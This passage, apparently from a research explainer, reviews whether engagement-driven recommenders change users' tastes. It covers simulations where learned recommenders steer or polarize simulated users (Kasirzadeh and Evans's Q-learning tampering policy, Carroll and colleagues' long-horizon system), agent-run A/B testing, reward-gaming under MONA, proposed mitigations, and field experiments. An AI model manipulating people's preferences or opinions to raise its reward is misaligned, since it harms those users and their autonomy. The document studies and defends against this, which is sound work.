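The researchers then built a simulated news site with ten types of users and ten types of articles. In each step, a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on something. Two rules change the users. The more a type of user likes the top article, the more often users of that type return. Each time a type of article appears at the top, their interest in it rises a little and their other interests fall. The first rule represents the audience effect of inflammatory articles, and the second represents the effect of repeated exposure to false stories.

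Each recommender was a small neural network trained by supervised learning to predict the user's click. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each. They repeated each trial from the same random starting points with population-based training, which replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate ones every ten steps.

With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, and the audience and users' interests changed faster too. Interests also changed more overall. In a typical run, a single type of user made up nearly the whole audience after a few hundred steps.

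A recommender that predicts clicks well could cause some of this just by putting articles people like at the top, which brings those people back. Krueger and colleagues therefore also compared recommenders with the same accuracy. Above about 60% accuracy, those trained with the outer loop caused more of both kinds of shift, but at low accuracy they caused less. The researchers conclude that only fairly strong learners pick up the incentive.

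The users in this simulation change because its designers wrote rules that change them, and the designers call it an extremely crude representation of reality. It provides no evidence that real readers change in these ways or at these speeds. It can test whether an outer loop makes an existing shift faster or larger, but even that result depended on the settings. It held when the site began with roughly equal numbers of each type of user and the audience changed faster than people's interests did.

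On the simulated site, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift with population-based training, and without that outer loop it mainly made learning harder. The method works best when the copies of the environment stay alike, but each copy of the site developed a different audience, so a recommender that suited one copy could be wrong for the next.

### Do a company's A/B tests work the same way?

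Krueger and colleagues did not study A/B testing, so applying their results to it is an inference. The similarity is clearest in the sports example. Retraining would never replace the model that predicts 0.5 with the one that predicts 0.9, but a company that ran both in an A/B test would find that the second had a lower error and more clicks. If the company picked the winner, it would have selected a model for its effect on the reader, even if nobody intended or noticed this. The users in each group usually stay with the same ranker throughout a test, so a ranker's results include the effects of any changes it causes in them during that time.

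A company's cycle of tests is a weaker outer loop than population-based training in other ways. Population-based training copies whole networks every few steps, whereas a company typically compares a few versions over one or two weeks, so tastes that take a year to change would hardly affect the result. Changes in what video makers produce reach both test groups, so they give neither ranker an advantage, much as under context swapping.

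Longer tests, such as some Google has run, can detect changes in users. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes measuring how people's tendency to click on search ads changes over time. The research paper behind it, *Focus on the Long-Term*, attributes the changes to the quality of the ads people had previously viewed or clicked. After poor ads, people learn to ignore ads in general. A 2022 blog post about the paper, also titled *Focus on the Long-term*, reports that showing fewer ads earned less at first but more in the long run, and that Google cut advertising on mobile devices by half because of this work. Here the outer loop took account of a change in users, and most of them would probably welcome the result.

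Many companies can run such comparisons. Collis reports in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms like Facebook run thousands of A/B tests a day and keep a holdout group of users who see none of the changes, to measure the combined effect of the changes over a longer period. A holdout group can show that many small changes have together altered how people behave, but not which change was responsible.

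At YouTube, software now runs much of the cycle. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents built on Google's Gemini language models. One proposes changes to a ranker, writes the code and screens the results on logged data. The other chooses the most promising versions for live tests and judges them by business metrics that take days or weeks to arrive. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the final results. The system runs on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten by hand.

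The agents can also rewrite the reward that the ranker learns from. In one case, they added a signal for whether the user was actively engaging with content on the site, which raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.05%. Wang and colleagues do not report whether any of these changes altered users' tastes. The ranker trains on rewards from a single session, so its training may not expose it to an incentive to change users over several weeks, but the agent that reads the delayed metrics could still be exposed to it. That agent's instructions include limits on some metrics, and engineers could add a limit on how much users change.

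Other companies and researchers are building similar systems. *RecHarness* (2026) lists three besides Google's and presents its own, partly because agents that propose changes freely have a low success rate. Work on language models suggests that relying on short-sighted training has the same weakness there. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) found that such training prevented multi-step strategies for gaming a reward, but that these strategies returned when the reward for each step depended on later outcomes.

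A company could randomly reassign users between two rankers every day to try to keep its tests from rewarding a ranker for changing users. Each ranker would then receive users that the other had changed, so neither would keep the benefit of changing them. But the test would also miss lasting improvements, including the one that led Google to show fewer ads.

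## Does maximizing engagement reward changing the user?

Poor ads cost Google revenue in the long run because they taught people to ignore ads. Stuart Russell argues that a feed can gain from changing its users. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he considers software that maximizes clicks and rejects the obvious idea that it should show people what they already like. "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," he writes. Zach Freitas-Groff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, quoted the passage and asked whether anyone had evidence that this was happening. The argument has four steps:

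1. The software that selects items maximizes clicks.
2. Predictable users click more, because the feed can show them items they are likely to click on. Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable.
3. What people see can make them more predictable.
4. The software therefore learns to select items that have this effect.

Russell counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. He repeated the argument in the BBC's Reith Lectures. According to Computing's *Social media*, he claimed there that these algorithms already change what people take in more effectively than any dictator in history.

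### Clicks and strong tastes

Step 1 is too simple, since current feeds rank by much more than clicks. This weakens the argument only slightly, because watch time and shares also depend on what users want. A bigger problem is that a myopic ranker is not rewarded for making a user click more next month, so the argument holds only if the system has a long horizon or an outer loop selects for later engagement.

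Step 2 is wrong if it means that predictability is enough. Someone who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but brings no clicks. A feed benefits from tastes it can satisfy often. Suppose one reader clicks on 20% of stories about each of five topics, while another clicks on 60% of political stories and 10% of stories about the other four. Both would click on 20% of an even mix. A feed that knows their tastes still gets a 20% click rate from the first reader, but gets 60% from the second by showing only politics.

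*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes an incentive to shift users toward tastes that are easier to satisfy, either because more content exists for them or because strong tastes bring more engagement than neutral ones. This incentive is not specific to politics, since a feed could gain as much from turning a casual viewer into a woodworking enthusiast.

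### Can a feed change what people want?

Freitas-Groff separates changes in what people want from changes in what they know. If YouTube introduces someone to a new channel, that person may watch its videos for months, so maximizing engagement rewards the introduction. But the person may always have liked that kind of video and simply not known about the channel. Freitas-Groff reads Russell's third step as the stronger claim that what people want changes even when what they know stays the same.

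A recent field experiment illustrates how hard the two are to tell apart. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that tried to get users to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos of celebrities encouraging viewers to rest, but only for a randomly selected group of users. Those users' late-night viewing rose 14.75% and their overall use rose 2.18% during the campaign week. Their engagement stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

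Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to detect their existing interest in them. The campaign supplied the missing data, and the recommender then showed those users more videos of that kind. On this account, the users' behavior changed for weeks while their tastes stayed the same. The researchers' evidence fits this explanation, but viewing records can't rule out that the videos also created some of the interest.

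Users may also resist being changed. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting. Under certain conditions, recommendations eventually have no direct effect on such a user's opinion, and the user can be better off despite consuming less. The model does not establish how many real users behave this way.

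*SimUSER* (2025) tested repeated exposure on language models simulating film viewers. The recommender offered 50 of them only action and horror films. After more than 20 pages of recommendations, they tended to rate those genres higher and very different genres lower. The models' training data probably includes descriptions of this effect in people, so their behavior adds little evidence that people respond the same way.

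### Would the gain be lost in noise?

Freitas-Groff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would learn to change its users, but he doubted that the systems of 2021 were doing so. Changing people is hard, so he expected any gain from making users more predictable to be too small to distinguish from random variation in clicks. He also expected it to be much smaller than the gain from showing people what they already like.

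Suppose, for illustration, that users click on 5% of the items they see, and that a thousand recommendations of one kind together raise this to 5.05%. To distinguish the increase from chance, a company could compare users who received the thousand recommendations with users who didn't. It would need about 1.5 million later recommendations in each group, which is easy for a large platform. But reinforcement learning requires attributing the increase to individual recommendations. If all thousand contributed equally, the effect of each is a thousandth as large, and detecting it takes a million times as much data, or 1.5 trillion recommendations per group.

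The objection therefore applies strongly to software that learns from individual recommendations. It applies less to A/B tests, which compare whole rankers, though short tests still miss slow changes in users' tastes.

Even a tiny effect on the user can be worth pursuing if the system finds it. With a discount factor of 0.99, all later recommendations together count 99 times as much as the current one. A system could show an item with a 4% chance of a click instead of one with a 5% chance, and still get more reward overall if this raised the chance of a click on every later item from 5% to slightly more than 5.01%. So an incentive can exist even when the effect is far too small for the system to detect.

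*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that the incentive to change a user grows with the horizon the system optimizes over. In its example, a system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first piece of conspiracy content at −100 but, once converted, rates each later piece at +100. If leaving him alone earns a reward of zero, converting him earns a total of −100 over one recommendation, zero over two, and a positive amount over three or more.

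They also prove a more general result for changes that are certain and permanent. If a changed user brings a higher average reward than the unchanged user ever could, a system with a long enough horizon has an incentive to cause the change, because the permanent gain eventually outweighs any one-time loss of reward. The theorem supports the second half of Russell's argument if such a change is possible and the system optimizes far enough ahead.

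A shorter horizon doesn't remove every incentive to influence people. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but reduces the user's trust later, so a myopic system would choose it every time, while a longer-horizon system could learn to avoid it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues say this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

### An incentive, a strategy or an accident

Maximizing engagement can reward changing users even if the feed never learns to do so. The feed has learned to change users if it recommends certain items because of their effect on what users do later. The change is accidental if the feed would have recommended the same items without that effect, as when De Pasquale and colleagues' platform pushed two simulated users apart.

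Observing users can't show whether a recommender changes them as a strategy or by accident, since they may change in the same way in both cases. A commenter in the forum discussion *Is The YouTube Algorithm Radicalizing You?* suggested a thought experiment to tell the two apart. If extreme political videos did not make people's views more predictable, would training still produce a model that recommends as many of them? The commenter guessed that it would, because extreme videos also get clicks right away. If so, a feed could radicalize people without any strategy for doing it.

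Kasirzadeh and Evans formalize the test by comparing the policy a system learned with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. If the two policies ever recommend something different in the same situation, the system exploits its influence on users.

The definition is broad. Suppose the users of a myopic feed become more partisan by accident. The feed will learn to show them more partisan posts than it would show to users who had never changed, so it could meet the definition without planning ahead.

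### User tampering

User tampering is a learned strategy of changing users' opinions or tastes so that they engage more later. Kasirzadeh and Evans use a causal influence diagram to find its source. In the diagram, squares are the system's decisions, circles are facts about the world, diamonds are rewards, and arrows run from causes to effects.

They imagine two new students, Alice and Bob (no relation to the conspiracy theorist), who each click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicks because his friends are in the cover photos. The platform's records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. The diagram therefore needs a circle for each user's hidden opinions, with an arrow to the user's next click. It also needs an arrow from each recommendation to those opinions, since reading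 can change people's minds. Together, these arrows form a path:

$$\text{recommendation}\to\text{hidden opinions}\to\text{later clicks}\to\text{reward}$$

The path makes user tampering possible. For tampering to be learnable in Kasirzadeh and Evans's sense, the system must also be able to change the user's opinions in a way that raises its expected reward. The diagram alone doesn't show whether such a change is possible.

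Their simulation includes such a change. A recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns 1 point per click. The five users differ in how often they click on each source. The "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the others. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the chance capped at 75%. The reverse holds for right-wing users, while the centrist never changes. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this on research suggesting that seeing opposing views can polarize people, but greatly simplified it.

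The paper does not give the size of the average factor, so this example uses an invented one to illustrate why tampering can increase clicks. Suppose each right-wing post multiplies the strong left user's chance of clicking a left-wing post by 1.1. Thirty left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average. Seven right-wing posts followed by 23 left-wing ones would get about 18, because the early posts raise the chance of a click on a left-wing post from 40% to the 75% maximum. If the factor is below about 1.026, this strategy gets fewer clicks than showing only left-wing posts.

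Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning and a discount factor of 0.999, then ran the learned policy 10,000 times with each user. With left-wing users, it showed left-wing and centrist posts for most of the first quarter of the session to identify the user. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, although these users rarely clicked on them. It then switched to left-wing posts for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it showed the centrist what the centrist already liked. The same phases appeared with four users who were not used in training.

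The tampering policy gained the recommender surprisingly few extra clicks. A crude alternative earned about as many clicks in total by recommending posts at random for the first third of the session and then sticking with the source that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept producing the tampering policy even though a less manipulative one was nearly as good. But the crude policy also polarizes people by accident, since about a third of its random posts come from the opposing side.

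The simulation doesn't resolve the objection about noise. The researchers chose basic Q-learning because it provably approaches the best policy with enough training. The recommender had three possible actions, and its simulated users changed within a few posts. A real recommender would have to detect a much fainter effect among millions of items.

Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), extends the idea to deliberate manipulation by rewarding a simulated recommender for moving users' political beliefs in a chosen direction. Sparr presents this as a warning about future systems and doesn't claim that anyone is doing it now. An operator who wants to change users also avoids part of the noise problem, because the system no longer has to learn that changing them increases engagement.

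### More engagement, by whose standards?

Carroll and colleagues' 2022 simulation compares myopic and long-horizon recommenders. It represents each user's taste and each item as an arrow that can point in any direction on a circle. If both arrows have a length of one, engagement equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

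The simulated users start with tastes near 130°. At each step they pick an item from a short list, usually one close to their taste. Their tastes then move toward directions they expect the feed to satisfy, though they also give weight to their present tastes.

Carroll and colleagues deliberately built in an incentive to manipulate users. They made users' choices less random in two regions of the circle, around 80° and 270°, with the strongest effect at 270°. A recommender gets more engagement from users who choose consistently, so it gains by moving users into these regions. The researchers acknowledge that real settings may not have this property.

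They scored the chosen items in three ways, using the user's taste at the time, the user's initial taste, and the taste the user would have developed with random recommendations. These are the average totals over 1,000 simulated runs:

| Taste used for scoring | Myopic | Long-horizon | Penalized myopic | Penalized long-horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
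| Under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the myopic one. But judged by users' initial tastes, the items they ended up choosing had slightly negative value. The system had moved most users to one part of the circle, then served them what they had come to like. The myopic system moved users in the same direction, but less far, and its training did not reward planning the change.

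In the penalized versions, the training objective gave all three scores equal weight. This raised the long-horizon system's score by initial tastes from −0.08 to 6.21. Its engagement score fell 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is lower than the simple myopic system's score, though the paper describes the loss as slight. A company that competes for users' time might not accept such a loss. The penalized system's good combined score is unsurprising because the researchers trained it to maximize that score.

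A real company can't observe people's tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues tested whether tastes could be estimated from ordinary records of what users see and choose. They trained a neural network on 7,500 short histories from simulated users. The network inferred each user's taste at every step and predicted how that taste would change under a new recommender. This lets a company check a recommender before releasing it, although the company has to assume a rule for how tastes lead to choices.

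The estimated scores put the recommenders in the correct order but understated the harm. The unpenalized long-horizon system had an estimated score of 1.28 by users' initial tastes, but its true score was −0.08. The penalized system scored 5.61 by the true users' initial tastes when trained on the estimated users, nearly as high as when trained on the true users.

### Companies that reward new habits

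Some companies now reward their recommenders for lasting changes in what people do. *Impatient Bandits* (2025), a paper by Spotify researchers, starts from the hypothesis that recommendations improve long-term satisfaction largely by helping people form listening habits, such as returning to the same podcast. One model predicts whether a person will briefly try an item. Another, the paper's "stickiness" model, predicts how strong a habit the person will form.

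*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* reports that Pinterest's rewards include getting people to adopt uses of the site beyond their established interests. The company has deployed the method in several parts of its service. Pinterest deliberately built the incentive to change what users do into the objective, so the software doesn't have to learn it.

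People's habits can change without their preferences changing. Someone who starts listening to a podcast every week may have found what they were looking for, and a Pinterest user who takes up gardening may be grateful. But the strength of a habit doesn't show whether the person is glad to have it, so a company that wants to avoid harmful influence needs some way to judge which changes are unwelcome.

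### Which changes are unwelcome?

The simplest standard is to judge recommendations by the user's initial preferences. This identifies the manipulation in Carroll and colleagues' simulation, but it also penalizes every change that people make for themselves. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics without the feed's influence. A system that kept scoring political articles by the user's old tastes would show too few of them.

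Scoring a system by the user's initial preferences doesn't guarantee that those preferences stay the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, although the life would make him unhappy. A system that serves his initial ambition would encourage him to write. He would come to hate being a poet, but the system would keep encouraging him because he wanted it at the start.

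Carroll, Dragan and colleagues also tried a standard they call natural preference shifts. Ideally, this is how people's tastes would develop if they could see everything available and decide for themselves what to attend to. Nobody can collect data under those conditions, so the researchers used random recommendations as a substitute.

A random feed is an odd model of a natural life, though, because it still selects what people see. If most of the available content is junk, they will see mostly junk. In the simulation, random recommendations moved tastes toward the region of the circle opposite the one the trained systems favored. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, call the reasoning behind this standard promising but its execution lacking.

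Ashton and Franklin would instead ask about meta-preferences, which are people's preferences about their own preferences. For example, a person may enjoy a film as a guilty pleasure but wish they didn't. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. If a feed of mushroom recipes led the author to enjoy them, the author would benefit, yet both the initial and the natural standard might count the change as harm.

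In practice, a platform could tell users what it thinks they like, say 1970s musicals, and let them reject the description. It could also warn them before showing something likely to change their tastes, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender might get around the standard by changing people's meta-preferences too. They believe these are more stable than ordinary preferences, but no one knows how easily a recommender could change them.

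Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, including people's initial, current and final ones. They found that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. Judging by final preferences, for instance, rewards a system for doing whatever makes people approve of it afterwards. The most cautious of the eight accepts a policy π only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would prefer it to inaction:

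$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\text{inaction})\quad\text{for every }\theta$$

Here θ is a possible version of the person, and *EU* is the total value that this version expects from the policy. The original Bob never wants conspiracy content and the converted Bob always does, so inaction is the only policy that passes.

Another approach is to limit the amount of change without deciding which changes are good. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes comparing people's preferences under a new system with those under a baseline policy, then capping both the shift in any one step and the cumulative difference over time. Suppose the gap grows by 0.01 every week. A cap of 0.02 on each week's shift would never stop it, but the weekly gaps would add up to 0.55 after ten weeks, exceeding a cumulative limit of 0.5. If a company can't observe preferences directly, it could offer both groups the same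 fixed set of options and compare their choices. The company would still have to pick a baseline, and *Constructive Alignment* notes that the right one depends on people's culture and stage of development.

### Removing the incentive

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to avoid deciding which preferences are good. They call part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. Their method trains a system to ignore any reward it would gain by changing the delicate part.

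They illustrate this with a robot-like agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is blocking the short path. Taking the long path earns 1 point, while pushing the person into a river and taking the short path earns 10, so an ordinary agent pushes the person. Under the new objective, the agent scores each plan as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it can still respond to changes it did not plan.

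For a feed, the method scores recommendations by the preferences that users would have had under some default:

$$\text{score}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[\text{engagement with items from }\pi,\text{ given preferences under the default}\big]$$

The default can be people's initial preferences or an estimate of how their preferences would develop under random recommendations. These are the same disputed baselines as before, but the aim here is to remove the reward for influencing people, and the system doesn't have to keep them close to the baseline.

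Farquhar and colleagues tested the new score on the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues built, where users become more interested in whatever the site shows them. They applied it in the outer loop that selects among recommenders. Across 100 runs of each method, the score slowed the change in users' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. Context swapping, Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, slowed the change at first but led to more change by the end.

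People's interests kept changing even with the new score. They also changed somewhat under completely random recommendations, and faster under accurate ones, because an accurate recommender shows the same topics more often. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that ordinary, unplanned influence is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves under pressure from many directions. They also note that their method would fail if the content a person already finds most interesting is also the content that would radicalize them, because a feed could then radicalize that person just by recommending what interests them most.

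## What experiments show about opinions and tastes

Simulations can't settle whether real feeds radicalize people or change their tastes. Experiments with real users can measure what a feed shows people, what they choose to do with it, and what they think or like afterwards.

A change in what people see is weak evidence of a change in what they click on, and a change in clicks is weak evidence of a change in opinions or wants. Someone who is shown twice as many angry posts may scroll past all of them. Someone who clicks on more of them may just be clicking on what is there, and would click on something else if the feed changed. Opinions can also change while wants stay the same, as when a voter who cares about honesty learns that a candidate lied. Preference shift, a change in what people want, is therefore especially hard to establish.

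Researchers assigned 2,000 Republicans and Democrats to one of three feeds on the social network Bluesky around the 2024 US election, according to Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Detox for Social Media*. Compared with a feed that put the newest posts first, a feed ranked by engagement had about 37% more moral outrage and political content before the election and nearly 80% more after it. But people with the engagement feed did not interact with toxic or moralizing posts any more than people with the other feeds did, according to MediaCat's *Study*.

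### The viewer or the algorithm?

A feed depends partly on what its user has already chosen, so a partisan feed may simply reflect the user's own views. Some earlier studies of YouTube had bots (automated accounts) or people click on videos by fixed rules, and found that blindly following the recommendations led to ideologically biased videos. Others tracked real people's viewing over many months and found that, on average, it did not become more radical over time or during long sessions. Neither method compares what a person watched with what the same person would have watched by following the recommendations alone.

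*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) compared what people watched with what they would have watched by following YouTube's recommendations. The study drew 125 viewing histories, most of them heavy in far-right videos, from the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. For each history, four bots first watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had identical information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the person's real history. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations: one always took the top video in the sidebar, one took a random sidebar video, and one took a random homepage video.

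The bots that followed YouTube's recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. Hosseinmardi and colleagues scored each video by the political leaning of its channel, on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.08. The baseline gap between the person's choices and the top sidebar videos was 0.029 (interval 0.027 to 0.032). Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by about 0.003, so thirty of them would add about 0.09, more than one standard deviation. A separate test with far-left viewers had similar results.

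The result for extreme viewers is not very surprising, because almost any other selection of YouTube videos would be more moderate than the mostly far-right videos they already watch. Centrist viewers are a better test of whether YouTube pulls people toward the extremes. For them, the recommended videos stayed close to the center and differed little from what they had actually watched.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues also tested how quickly YouTube adjusts when a viewer's choices change. A bot watched 30 far-right videos, then switched to videos from a centrist viewer's history. Within about 30 videos of the switch, its sidebar looked like a centrist's, but a few far-right videos still appeared on its homepage after 90. Starting with 120 far-right videos slowed the change on the homepage but not in the sidebar.

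These results apply to YouTube after 2019, when it changed its recommender and said the change cut viewing of "borderline" content and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70%. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion in a wider review of research, *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, where they call it a misperception that algorithms are largely responsible for people's exposure to problematic content.

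An audit with bots cannot detect preference shift, because bots have no preferences. In this audit, the difference between what a person watched and what was recommended counts as the person's preference. But the person had used YouTube before the study began, perhaps for years. If earlier recommendations had created a taste for far-right videos, the method would attribute that taste to the person rather than to the recommender.

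### Months of random posts

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment that turned off personalization for some users of an Indian app that resembles TikTok and has about 200 million users. The paper calls the app TipTop, a pseudonym. From February to the end of 2023, about 2 million randomly chosen users got random posts in their language, while 6 million others kept the ordinary feed. The main analysis covers 231,814 of these users, all active on the Hindi version. Users had agreed to such tests in the app's terms of service but did not know they were in this one, so they could not have changed their behavior to please the researcher.

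Kalra focused on toxic posts, which she identified with software that estimates how likely a comment is to make people leave a discussion. Most of the toxic political posts attacked India's Muslim minority. In the first month, people with the ordinary feed viewed 19 toxic posts on average, and people with the random feed viewed 27% fewer. They also shared 20% fewer toxic posts. Because sharing fell less than viewing, they shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw.

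The averages combine opposite changes in what people saw. Without the random feed, the fifth of users with the most toxic feeds before the experiment would have viewed about 38 toxic posts in the month. The random feed cut that number by 49%, but these users shared only 34% fewer toxic posts. The fifth with the least toxic feeds would have viewed about 10. The random feed showed them 3 more, but they did not share any more toxic posts than before.

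If seeing toxic posts quickly gave people a taste for them, that last group should have started sharing more. Their behavior is some of the best available evidence against a fast preference shift, although three extra posts in a month is little exposure. Kalra concludes that users' tastes are largely fixed, and uses a model to estimate that a 1% cut in toxic exposure reduces toxic sharing by only 0.16%. Because the model assumes fixed preferences, this estimate isn't independent evidence for them.

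People with the random feed viewed 14% fewer posts overall, which would account for about half of the 27% fall in exposure. Kalra's later summary of the work in *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour* (2026) attributes the fall mainly to lower use of the app by people with a stronger interest in toxic posts. The people with the most toxic feeds also reported spending more time on other apps.

A survey of more than 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups, and was precise enough to rule out differences as small as five percentage points. But TipTop was a minor part of most users' media. Before the experiment, the average user in the study spent about 14 minutes a day on it, while social media users in India average 142 minutes a day across all platforms. Changing a tenth of someone's social media might not affect their politics, even if changing all of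 it would.

### Measuring a taste for films or music

Sharing is an imperfect measure of taste because people also share posts to impress friends or fit in. The campaign to get late-night viewers to go to bed illustrated that viewing is no better a measure.

A site could instead ask people to rate each film or song, but the rating can depend on what the site displays beside it. Suppose a viewer would give a film three stars, but gives it four because the site displays a predicted rating of 4.5. This is anchoring, in which people's answers shift toward a number they have just seen. The viewer didn't enjoy the film any more, but the recommender receives a rating that makes its prediction look more accurate than it was.

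Researchers could separate anchoring from a change in taste by raising the displayed prediction for some randomly chosen viewers and lowering it for others, then later asking for a second rating with no prediction on the screen. If the two groups' second ratings matched, the display had changed only the first rating. If they still differed, the researchers would have to check whether people were remembering their earlier answers. One way would be to offer both groups the same list of unfamiliar films in the same style and compare what they picked.

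### Switching a feed off, and on

The best-known experiment on feeds and politics is the three-month test of chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram mentioned earlier, which took place during the 2020 US election. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that the test also measured the political attitudes of consenting participants. People with the chronological feed saw more posts from untrustworthy sources, more political content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook, but the study detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes. Related experiments in the same collaboration with Meta, which owns both platforms, removed reshared posts or showed people less from sources that shared their politics, and also found no effect on political attitudes.

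Critics later disputed what the study had compared. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* points out that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its ranking after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, and that Guess and colleagues did not account for them. The comparison group therefore had an unusually cautious feed for part of the study. This matters most for the finding about untrustworthy sources, because Facebook's ordinary ranking might have compared less favorably with a chronological feed. The finding about attitudes is less directly affected. It still holds for the two feeds tested, but it may not apply to Facebook's ranking in a normal month.

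The participants had already used ranked feeds for years, and the experiment measured what happened when the ranking stopped. Any effects from those years may have lasted after it stopped, so the result doesn't show that ranking had no effect.

In a 2023 experiment reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. X let users choose between the two feeds at the time. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for the first group and off for the second.

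These are the estimated effects, in standard deviations. For the political opinions, positive numbers mean a shift in a conservative or pro-Russian direction.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities | 0.111 | 0.035 |
| Criminal investigations of Donald Trump | 0.083 | 0.000 |
| War in Ukraine | 0.123 | 0.007 |
| All these opinions combined | 0.124 | 0.017 |
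| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | −0.004 | 0.002 |

The 95% interval for the combined effect of switching on is 0.04 to 0.21. About 25% of the people who switched to the algorithmic feed considered the investigations of Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. The reported P value implies a margin of about 0.04 either way on the combined estimate for switching off, so the data rule out a full reversal (−0.12).

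Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm introduced users to conservative activists, some users followed them, and posts from those accounts would still appear in a chronological feed later. Among the people who began on the chronological feed and shared their account names, 11.7% of those who switched followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The difference is only about ten people, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the change in opinions. People who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed may also react differently to political posts. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits did not remove the asymmetry, but unrecorded traits could still explain part of it.

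This finding could reconcile the results of the X experiment with those of the 2020 experiment. A chronological feed contains posts from accounts the user chose to follow, and the algorithm may have influenced those choices. If so, turning the algorithm off removes only part of its effect.

The direction of the change may be weak evidence about engagement as an objective. Conservative posts were 2.9 percentage points more common in X's algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts were 1.0 point more common. Gauthier and colleagues note that such effects depend on the platform owner's preferences and the period. Ranking by engagement could favor the liberal side, or neither, with other users or on another site.

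### Moving hostile posts up or down

Neither switch affected how hostile X users felt toward the other party. Political scientists call this hostility affective polarization and often measure it with a "feeling thermometer," on which people rate a party's supporters from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, published in *Science* in November 2025, describes a different experiment on X in which a more targeted change to the feed did affect hostility.

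An earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), describes the design in detail. The researchers recruited 1,256 American users in the summer of 2024. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which checked every political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile. After three days of ordinary use, the extension changed the feed for seven days. In one experiment it moved hostile posts far down the feed, and in the other it inserted extra ones near the posts people were reading. Each experiment had its own control group with an unchanged feed.

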